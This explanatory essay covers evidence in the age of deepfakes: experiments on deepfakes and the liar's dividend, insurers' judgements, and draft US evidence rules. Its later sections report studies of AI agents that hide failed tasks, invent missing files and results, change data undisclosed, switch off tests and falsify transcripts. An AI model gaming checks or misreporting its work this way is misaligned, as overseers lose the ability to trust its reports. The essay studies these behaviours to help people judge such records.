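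The lies did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. But all five original experiments took place before today's generators became widely available. If people come to think that a video is as easy to invent as a written quotation, the results for written reports may better predict how they will respond to video.

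### Do people doubt evidence against their own side?

Christopher Lucas, a political scientist, and his colleagues ran two experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that people were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the supporting evidence. Lucas attributes this to partisan motives. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a similar earlier finding that people were less likely to spot a deepfake when they agreed with its content.

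Different levels of doubt don't prove that people are weighing evidence unfairly, though. Suppose a video has a ratio of 4. A supporter who gave the accusation a 20% chance should move to 50%, and an opponent who gave it 50% should move to 80%. The supporter still doubts the accusation more, but both have given the video the same weight. To find bias, researchers would have to measure beliefs before and after the video and check whether people give the same evidence a lower ratio when it hurts their own side.

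Ternovski and colleagues planned to use the Romney clip to examine politically motivated doubt, but Romney had become divisive among Republicans by the time they ran the experiment. The liar's dividend experiments suggest that party loyalty is only part of the explanation. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. These figures measure willingness to support the politician, not what either group believed about the evidence.

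The experiments give limited support to the fear of entrenchment. People become more suspicious of genuine evidence when they hear about fakes, as the theory predicts. But they rarely dismiss evidence entirely, and they often give some weight to videos that they should ignore. Most of these experiments also measured a single judgement, whereas entrenchment develops as people weigh many pieces of evidence over time.

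### From the laboratory to real decisions

Researchers usually tell participants to look for fakes, which changes how they watch. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study that first let people watch without that instruction. Of those who unknowingly saw a deepfake, 33% noticed something odd, compared with 34% of those who saw only real videos. Of those who were warned, 78.4% still failed to identify the fake. The study, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, suggests that warnings may depend on viewers trusting whoever issues them, since viewers can't see the flaws for themselves.

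Laboratory tasks also remove most of what people use to judge evidence in ordinary life. A participant who sees one picture of a stranger's car can't look up the customer's history, call the garage or ask for another photograph, as a claims handler could. Poor results in the laboratory therefore don't prove that a claims department would do as badly.

The share of fakes may matter most. Half the pictures that people saw in *Can You Trust What You See?* were fake, but suppose only 50 out of 1,000 photographs sent to an insurer are. The even-handed viewer in the first table would catch about 35 of the fakes and reject about 290 real photographs. The suspicious viewer would catch about 42 fakes and reject 475 real photographs, so she would catch seven more forgers but also turn away about 180 more honest customers.

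With so few fakes, the AI models' tendency to avoid calling pictures fake looks more sensible. At the rate measured in the study, GPT-5.1 would catch 16 of the 50 fakes and might reject no real photographs. That estimate is optimistic, because forgers would choose the generator whose fakes the model missed most often, and GPT-5.1 caught only 1.5% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The model also made no errors on 200 real photographs, but its true error rate on real photographs could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean rejecting photographs from about 14 of the insurer's 950 honest customers.

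The best criterion therefore depends on how common fakes are, and on whether it is worse to pay a forger or to turn away an honest customer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public reports up to October 2026 and concluded that the reports cannot be used to measure how often people misuse current image generators. An insurer can inspect a sample of cars to estimate how common fakes are, but someone watching videos at home has no comparable way to find out how suspicious to be.

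## Who should have to prove that a record is real or fake?

A court has to reach a verdict even when it is unsure whether a video is real. Judges dealt with forged wills and lying witnesses long before cameras existed, and they developed rules about who has to prove what. Lawyers now disagree about whether those rules still work when anyone can make a convincing recording of an event that never happened.

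### Authentication and its two errors

In American federal courts, the party that offers a recording must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims it is. A judge who doubts the recording can still admit it, because the jury decides how far to believe it.

This low bar is consistent with probability theory. In law, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable, which amounts to a likelihood ratio other than 1. A recording that might be fake can easily meet that test.

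A court can err by admitting a fake record or by rejecting a genuine one, which happens when the judge excludes it or jurors disbelieve it.

Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* describes what appears to be the first deepfake video submitted to a court as authentic evidence. In a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness on video had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches. She rejected the exhibit, but a better generator would not have left those flaws.

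*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to someone's indictment in federal court. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation. No one mentioned the fabrication at a public hearing until the informant's own sentencing, for obstructing justice, and it remains unclear whether the informant used AI.

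Jurors' rejection of a genuine recording is harder to spot than their acceptance of a fake, because the recording looks like any other exhibit that failed to persuade them. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, defence lawyers have begun to use a "deepfake defense", in which they cast doubt on real evidence by pointing out how easy it is to make fakes. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the forensics expert Hany Farid suggests that lawyers could attack genuine police body-camera footage this way, and that the tactic might work where people distrust the police.

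So far, a general warning about deepfakes has not been enough to keep a recording out of evidence. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, but police never found the device that made the video. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video. The defendant's lawyer had pointed only to famous deepfakes, not to any sign that someone had manipulated this recording.

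A forger who knew about the tattoo could have included it, but the defendant gave the court no reason to think such a forger existed.

### Cheng's base rates

Cheng thinks the existing rules can handle deepfakes. He argues that jurors start with a rough idea of how often a given kind of evidence is genuine and revise it as forgery gets easier or harder. Printed letterhead was once harder to fake than a handwritten note because printing equipment was expensive. Now that colour printers are cheap, people have more reason to trust the handwritten note.

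Photographs had a similar history. Courts first admitted them only as illustrations of what a witness said. Cheng, drawing on the legal historian Jennifer Mnookin, gives several reasons. Judges feared that such accurate pictures would replace the jury's judgment, and they disliked evidence that seemed to prove itself without a witness. They could also apply their existing rules for diagrams to photographs.

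Cheng thinks this theory was backwards when photographs were hard to fake, because a photograph gave jurors a reason to believe the witness. If fakes became free and undetectable, the theory would be right. An image would then be worth only as much as the "human being's credit" behind it, in the words of an early twentieth-century treatise.

Jurors may trust recordings too much until they learn how easy faking has become. Cheng replies that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars. He says courts usually handle these errors with cross-examination and expert evidence, but acknowledges that New Jersey went further with eyewitnesses, requiring special jury instructions and a hearing before the judge.

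A single base rate is too crude for some disputes, though, because some parties have far more to gain from a fake than others do. If jurors respond to deepfakes only by becoming more suspicious, as people did in the experiments on warnings, they will reject more genuine recordings as well as more fakes.

Cheng worries more about jurors who start from very different levels of trust. Suppose a genuine recording would prove that a guard hit a prisoner, while a fake would leave the probability of the assault at 30%. A juror who is 95% sure that the recording is genuine should think the assault 96.5% likely. A juror who is only 50% sure should think it 65% likely. In a civil case, the prisoner needs to show only that the assault is more likely than not, so both jurors would find for him. In a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, they might well disagree.

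New rules of evidence can't make those two jurors trust the same sources. Cheng points out that members of disfavoured groups may struggle to get jurors to believe them at all, and that jurors who distrust doctors or scientists may reject sound expert evidence. He considers this a greater danger to the courts than deepfakes.

### Testing the story around a recording

Diamantis and colleagues also want few changes to procedure, although they assume that some fakes will be undetectable from their content. They argue that courts faced the same problem a century ago with oral testimony, paintings and other easily falsified evidence. They would rely on the adversarial process, in which each side presents evidence and attacks the other's. Jurors would judge a recording together with the circumstances that make it more or less believable.

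If an employee submits an audio recording of her manager threatening her, her lawyer might also call a coworker who heard the threat and present a complaint she sent the same afternoon. The manager's lawyer might ask why she kept the recording secret for eight months, and show that the manager was on a plane at the time of the alleged threat. This evidence would be just as useful if the recording were a perfect fake, because it doesn't depend on how the recording sounds.

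Diamantis and colleagues expect the biggest change in jurors, who would stop trusting recordings automatically and get better at judging them. They think this could even strengthen people's sense of what is real. This prediction is hopeful, and the remedy works only if both sides have the means to investigate.

That condition often fails in family courts, where many people have no lawyer. Brinsa mentions a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* also identifies litigants without lawyers as a particular difficulty. It advises courts not to rely heavily on detection software, which can give different results for the same file. The Texas case shows another gap, because an American grand jury normally hears only the prosecution before it indicts someone.

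### Stricter tests

Others want judges to keep more recordings from jurors. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, urge federal rule-makers to adopt new rules for AI evidence. Under the wording in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), a challenger would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to show that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect", meaning it helps prove the facts more than it unfairly sways the jury.

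Judges can already exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence, but normally only if the danger of prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. That test favours admitting evidence, and the proposal would make it favour excluding suspect items. But a recording's value depends on whether it is genuine, so the judge would still have to estimate that. A shocking but genuine video could also fail the test more easily than a dull forgery, such as a faked clip of a lorry leaving a depot, even if the case depended on the lorry.

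Delfino (2025) warns that the usual methods of authentication, such as witness testimony and checks on a file's metadata (details of when and how it was made), may miss AI manipulation. She has argued that the judge should first decide whether a recording is more likely than not authentic. John LaMonaca has proposed requiring other evidence to corroborate the recording.

Corroboration would be most useful if the proponent could not easily have forged it too. But a strict corroboration requirement would exclude genuine recordings of private events that left no other trace. In the Iowa case, its effect would have depended largely on whether the woman's recognition of her room and the tattoo counted as corroboration.

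Capra (2024) listed several of these proposals alongside the option of changing nothing. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Mitchell finds that deepfake allegations have affected very few cases, but with "staggeringly inconsistent results". Mitchell also finds that some earlier critics of a special rule for AI now want one.

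### The draft federal rule

The body that recommends changes to the federal rules has written a compromise but hasn't adopted it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. A party who claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". A bare accusation is not enough.
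2. If the challenger does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

The challenger would normally have to give reasonable notice before trial. The draft also covers items that courts usually accept without a supporting witness, such as newspapers.

The first step sets a fairly low bar for the challenger, who must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the record was fabricated but need not prove that it was. This step would also change little in practice, since Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that an objection without supporting evidence already fails in most federal courtrooms.

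The second step would be a larger change. A witness who recognizes a recording would ordinarily no longer be enough to authenticate it, because the witness might sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. Cheng expects trust to return to the witness, but on this reasoning that applies only to witnesses who were in the room and can testify about the event itself, not to those who only recognize a voice.

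Brinsa describes a later memo, dated 15 September 2026, by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals. Capra suggests eight facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- the absence of the original file
- gaps in the record of who has held the item
- sound or synchronization glitches
- the proponent's known use of generative AI
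- independent evidence that contradicts the item

These facts would differ in strength. Messaging services routinely strip metadata from genuine photographs, so missing metadata may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A hotel record placing the supposed speaker in another country would be far stronger evidence of forgery. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight facts concern what someone can see or hear in the recording, so the draft could still be useful against fakes with no visible flaws.

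The draft does not directly address jurors who conclude that they can't trust any recording. The committee thinks judges can already stop lawyers from encouraging that conclusion. In one federal case, an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In another, a court overturned a judgment after the defence argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

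These limits protect genuine recordings, but they also make it harder for jurors to learn in court how easy forgery has become. Cheng's theory depends on jurors knowing this, so they would have to learn it outside court or from an expert testifying about the disputed item.

### Why the committee is waiting

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) described the draft in May as "prepared, but not approved". It saw no current need for an amendment but planned to keep a finished text ready in case one became necessary.

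A survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, influenced this decision. Of the 931 judges who responded, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it happen once. But the survey counted challenges, and a successful fake may go unchallenged. The response rate was 45%, and the survey did not cover state courts, which hear most family cases.

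The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and heard from a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check content. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said that synthetic media now takes little money or time to make, and that people can't distinguish recent examples from real recordings.

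Both have worked on media-labelling systems, so they know the problem well, but their warning also favours the approach their employers support. The warning was a prediction about detection, and the panel included several forensic and academic experts from outside the industry.

The committee had not approved the rule by that meeting. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence.

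### Which error does each rule risk?

An invented example shows how the burden of proof affects the two errors. Suppose parties offer 1,000 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, each with a witness ready to vouch for it. Challengers can find some evidence of fabrication for 40 of the fakes, and also for 50 of the genuine recordings because of bad luck such as lost metadata. If proponents have to prove authenticity, they succeed with 80% of the genuine recordings and 20% of the fakes. An independent source corroborates 60% of the genuine recordings and 5% of the fakes.

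| What the court requires | Fakes admitted | Genuine recordings excluded | Share of admitted recordings that are fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A vouching witness | 100 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | 68 | 10 | 6.4% |
| Proof of authenticity for every recording | 20 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Independent corroboration for every recording | 5 | 400 | 0.8% |

The draft rule excludes few genuine recordings because most never face an inquiry. It would be much weaker against perfect fakes. If challengers could find evidence against only 5% of the 100 fakes, the same share as for genuine recordings, the court would admit 96 of them. If a bare accusation could trigger an inquiry, opponents would have reason to challenge every damaging recording, and the results would approach those in the third row.

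Even among the 90 recordings that face an inquiry, 50 are genuine, or about 56%. A judge who considered how rare fakes are could therefore find such a recording more likely than not authentic before its proponent offered anything further, while a judge who ignored their rarity would demand much more. The draft doesn't specify which approach to use, so two judges could apply the same rule very differently.

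If a judge admits a fake recording, jurors may still recognize it as fake, but they can't consider a genuine recording that the judge excludes. This is a good argument for a low standard of admission if jurors judge recordings well, but a weak one if they do little better than guess. The harm from a wrong ruling also depends on who offers the recording. Admitting a fake from the prosecution could send an innocent person to prison, but so could excluding a defendant's genuine alibi video.

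Canadian law partly considers who had the opportunity to forge a record. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a person who offers an electronic document must meet a low standard for authentication, similar to the American one, and must also show that the system that stored it was reliable. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, a court will presume the system was reliable if the opposing party kept the record, or if an outside business kept it in the ordinary course of its work and the person offering it did not control the process. Such a presumption makes sense when forgery is easy, because a party is unlikely to have forged a record that its opponent kept.

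### What a signed recording proves

When photographs were first used as evidence, judges often asked for the negatives, according to Farid. A digital file has no negative, but a camera can attach a signed record of the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members.

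The device or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the content. It then adds statements about the file, such as the recording time and any edits, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the hash no longer matches, the content has changed since the signing.

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed this content and these statements, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, since the device's clock may be wrong or a thief may have stolen the key. It also doesn't show that the depicted event happened, since a camera can sign a recording of a staged accident or of a deepfake playing on a screen.

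This limits how strongly a signed photograph can support a claim. Suppose 5% of an insurer's false claimants would use a signing camera to photograph genuine damage from an earlier accident. The false-report rate is then at least 5%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however secure the signature is. The insurer could raise that limit by checking its records of earlier damage.

A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery as long as most genuine recordings are unsigned. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that some generators add to mark their output as synthetic, have a similar limitation. Finding one is good evidence that AI was involved, but a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

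If courts began to expect signatures, they would also favour people who had the right equipment and kept the original file. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly rely on a recording's history, which usually belongs to someone, often a company. The woman in Iowa received her video from someone else and had no access to its history. A rule requiring signed provenance would have prevented her from using the video, although the court had other good reasons to accept it.

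### Authentic records that are wrong

An untampered file can still contain false information. In Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, innocent people were convicted partly because of records from a faulty accounting system. Authentication doesn't address this problem, so the committee has drafted a separate Rule 707 for evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated. It would apply, for example, if a witness who only operated a facial recognition system presented its result without an expert.

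Under this draft, the proponent would have to show from the start that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. This would ordinarily require an expert. Judges would consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined it, what records it kept or deleted, and whether someone else could reproduce the result.

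If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the output. The party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

Furman reports that public comments on an earlier version were mixed. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but postponed it for further study. The two drafts place the first burden on different parties. Someone who calls a recording fake must give a reason before the party offering it has to prove anything, while someone who offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert must show that it is reliable even if nobody has found a mistake. This makes sense when most recordings are genuine but nobody has measured how often the AI system is wrong, particularly if the other side can't access the system to look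 for errors.

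## How often do AI systems fabricate the records their overseers read?

A judge who doubts an AI system's output can ask how often that system is wrong. Overseers, the people responsible for checking what an AI system has done, also need to know how often an AI agent gives a false account of its own work. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some take thousands of steps on a single task, so an overseer may read only a small part of the records from each task.

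### Which records does the agent write?

| Record | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the work | The agent |
| Written reasoning | The agent |
| Files | The agent, or another program such as a download tool |
| Screenshots | Other software, though the agent may choose what to capture |
| Test results | The test software, though the agent may have written or changed the tests |
| Logs kept by other software | That software, as long as the agent can't edit them |

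A file's name doesn't show whether the agent downloaded the file or made it up. Written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do, can be revealing, but it is the agent's own account. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this text need not reflect the process that produced a model's answer. A transcript, the full log of one run, usually mixes the agent's words with output from other programs.

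False records can arise in several ways. Suppose an overseer asks an agent to run ten tests, two of which would fail, and the agent reports that all ten passed. The agent may have run them all and honestly misread the output, run only eight and overstated the result, run none and invented the passes, or run all ten and altered the log so that the two failures look like passes. The summary is the same in every case, so an overseer who reads only the summary can't tell which happened.

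### Failures missing from the report

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured how often agents leave a failure out of their final report. They judge each task twice, once from the report and once from the full record of what the agent did, and score success as 1 and failure as 0. "Upward deception" occurs when:

score from the report > score from the full record

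The term describes a report that looks like a success when the record shows a failure. It comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors, but the definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so it also covers honest errors.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. In each task, an obstacle prevented the agent from doing what the user had asked. The table shows how often agents didn't mention the obstacle. The third row counts only runs in which the agent also used the wrong file.

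| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The tool for reading files was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file wouldn't open, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| There was no download tool | 72.1% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

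Agents also invented the missing file in 22.3% of the runs without a download tool and in 45% of the runs where the file didn't exist. These figures exclude files that contained any hint that they were synthetic. In some runs the agent wrote a medical record or a policy report, saved it under the name the user had given, and analyzed it as if it were the real document.

Such cases are hard to explain as honest mistakes. In another run, the agent searched for a drug dose, got back "Dose found: None", and then reported a specific dose.

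Guo and colleagues studied three models further and found that agents reported failures more often when the user didn't demand an answer in a strict format. For one model, removing that demand reduced the share of runs with an unreported failure from 87.5% to 47.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but they still left out between 25% and 50% of failures.

### Papers written by AI agents

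A scientific paper is also a summary, and anyone with the code and data behind it can check whether it is accurate. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out machine learning studies from start to finish, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes, so that neither system would have seen it before, and deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a method that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be a warning sign.

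In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% three times and 97.5% once. It got these scores by using only part of the data or generating new data, not by looking at the test answers. It changed the data in five runs altogether, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. It wrote in its logs that the change would make training or prototyping faster. Both systems had run real experiments, but these differed from the ones their papers described.

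Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue. They gave each system five candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers are supposed to save test data for a final check. A system that uses the test score to choose among experiments will make its method look better than it is.

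These problems were hard to see in the finished papers. An AI auditor that read only the papers was 51% accurate at judging whether they were flawed, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the flaws by hand, so the test was partly artificial.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes a talk in which Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper's claims are more cautious, and it mainly documents undisclosed changes to the data. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" but said such systems already carry warnings that people must oversee every stage.

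### Results from newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on harder work. Ten scientists helped set 15 research problems that followed on from existing papers. Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Their instructions included rules on integrity; for example, every number in a paper had to match an entry in the logs. An AI judge checked each paper, its code and its logs, and found that 114 of the 135 papers broke at least one rule.

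| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 54.4% to 66.5% |

In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them directly into the code. Many of the discrepancies were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalyzed the judge's decisions, mention an agent that reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and one that reported ten repetitions of an experiment it had run nine times.

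Some false claims came from poor checking. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that the work was complete, but compared it with the launch list instead of the original plan. The check showed that all 41 runs had finished, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 transcripts and found overly lenient checks in 58.

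Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times while three older Claude models never did. But GPT-6 Astra, which had the best score, was also the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, using different software. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but 12 of the papers passed, compared with six under the original judge. The ranking of the developers may therefore be more reliable than the share of papers that failed.

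The judge also examined only a few of the numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers to the agent's files. It confirmed an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These are minimum figures, because the program misses many numbers that people can trace.

### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand. They could trace 158 to the experiment the agent had described. Of the remaining 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files as a different quantity, and six didn't appear at all. They conclude that unsupported numbers are usually real results in the wrong place. In one case, an agent credited its new method with a score from the older method it was trying to beat.

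This may understate how often agents invent numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately replaced the numbers with wrong ones, 88% of the wrong numbers still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would often match something by chance, and the reviewers would count it as misplaced. For example, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The agent may have confused the two numbers, or it may have invented the multiplier and the match was a coincidence.

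The sample also excluded whole numbers, so it would have missed an agent that claimed ten repetitions after doing nine. And an agent can report a true number but misdescribe the experiment behind it, for example by calling a comparison fair when it trained the two methods differently.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every number is real and in the right place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they had recognized what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator corrected for this selection.

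### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents usually work with automated tests, which seem more objective than a summary. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past evaluations for signs of cheating. In a set of 498 software repairs, it found five in which OpenAI's o4-mini had satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one, the agent was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it switched the check off instead. The test software then recorded a pass, which in Roth's terms was an authentic record but not a credible one.

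In the same set, CAISI found two more repairs in which another model, o3, had looked up how other programmers fixed the problem. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were more common. For example, o4-mini edited the test files in eight repairs, which had no effect because the scoring system restored the original files before grading. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases and that the counts don't describe any model's behavior in general.

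Newer models have behaved similarly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) tested how much agents could speed up the training of an image classifier. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all tried to change what the test software measured. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats.

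Serious problems appear to be much less common in everyday use. Researchers used AI judges to check 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling, which they defined as giving the user too favorable a picture of the work when the agent had the information to give an accurate one. In the public part of the sample, about 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, and about 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening or avoiding a review of its work.

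In one session, an AI agent was supposed to interview the user about a software design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them as instructions for other agents. The user found out only after wondering why nobody had asked any questions.

Agents have also altered transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from one incident.

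### Why the rates differ so widely

These figures range from 1% to more than 80%, largely because they measure different things. Guo and colleagues measured how often agents leave out a failure when they can't do a task as asked, so their rate is a share of failed tasks, not of all reports. If an agent failed at 5% of its ordinary tasks and left out 62.5% of those failures, about 3% of its reports would wrongly claim success.

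Lee and colleagues instead counted papers with at least one violation. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper. An agent that had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would still violate at least one in about 60% of its papers. A long research project gives an agent more opportunities to make a false statement than a short coding task does.

Other features of the studies make their figures too low. An altered log that deceives the judge counts as genuine, just as the insurer Aviva's count of suspect claims leaves out the fakes it never noticed. The rates of 1.8% and 1.9% from the coding sessions cover only severe cases, and the researchers called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove that the agent had misbehaved. An agent that quietly skips part of its work may leave no evidence of this in the transcript.

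So none of these figures is a general rate of fabrication. To estimate one, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary tasks and a way to check the results without relying on the agents' own records. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the models and kinds of work in the sample.

### How training can reward a convincing report

Developers often train an AI agent by having people or other AI models grade its work, then adjusting the agent to make highly graded behavior more common. If the graders rely on the agent's own report, this training can reward a convincing report of success even when the work failed.

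Suppose a grader gives an agent 2 points out of 10 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. A false report of success earns 8 points if the grader believes it and none if the grader catches it. If graders catch 20% of false reports, these earn an average of 6.4 points, so training will favor them over honest admissions. Graders would have to catch more than 75% to reverse this. If they gave honest admissions 7 points instead of 2, they would only have to catch more than 12.5%.

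This is similar to a forger weighing a possible gain against a possible penalty, but the agent doesn't have to weigh anything or intend to deceive. Training makes higher-scoring behavior more common, whatever produced it. If graders catch only clumsy false reports, training will also favor the convincing ones they miss.

Guo and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They suggest that training rewards answers more for looking helpful and complete than for using information the agent can verify. They add that when a tool fails, the agent often gets just a brief message such as "file not found", with no clear instruction to stop, so it may carry on as if the tool had worked. Their finding about strict answer formats fits this account, since an agent told to answer only "A", "B" or "C" has no obvious place to report a problem.

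Some evidence comes from training. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that found ways to pass tests during training without doing the work the tests were meant to check. But Guo and colleagues didn't compare agents trained under different grading systems, so their explanation of unreported failures is plausible but untested.

Training can also make reports more honest. OpenAI took measures against deception when it developed GPT-5, and Guo and colleagues think these probably explain its unusually good results on some tasks. When the file to download didn't exist, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem, and it labeled the substitute files it wrote as synthetic. But it failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of runs when the tool for reading files was broken, and in 72.5% when there was no download tool.

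## How should an overseer judge a record that an AI produced?

An overseer who reads an AI agent's log is in much the same position as the insurer who receives a photograph. The log should raise her confidence that the task succeeded only to the extent that the agent produces such logs more often after success than after failure. All figures in the example below are invented.

### A clean log and an independent rerun

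Suppose an overseer asks an agent to repair a billing program and thinks it 80% likely that the repair succeeded. After a successful repair, the log is clean (it shows no sign of trouble) 98% of the time. After a failed repair, it is still clean 60% of the time, because the agent may have missed its own mistake, skipped a test or left the failure out of the log. A clean log has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.6. It raises the odds of success from 4 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, so the overseer's estimate rises from 80% to only 87%.

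She then asks a colleague to rerun the repaired program on another computer, using tests the agent has never had access to. This rerun passes 95% of successful repairs and 2% of failed ones, a ratio of 47.5. A pass raises the odds from 6.5 to about 310, and her belief to 99.7%.

Out of 1,000 such tasks, she should expect the following.

| | Done | Failed | Share done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tasks | 800 | 200 | 80% |
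| Log not clean | 16 | 80 | 17% |
| Clean log | 784 | 120 | 87% |
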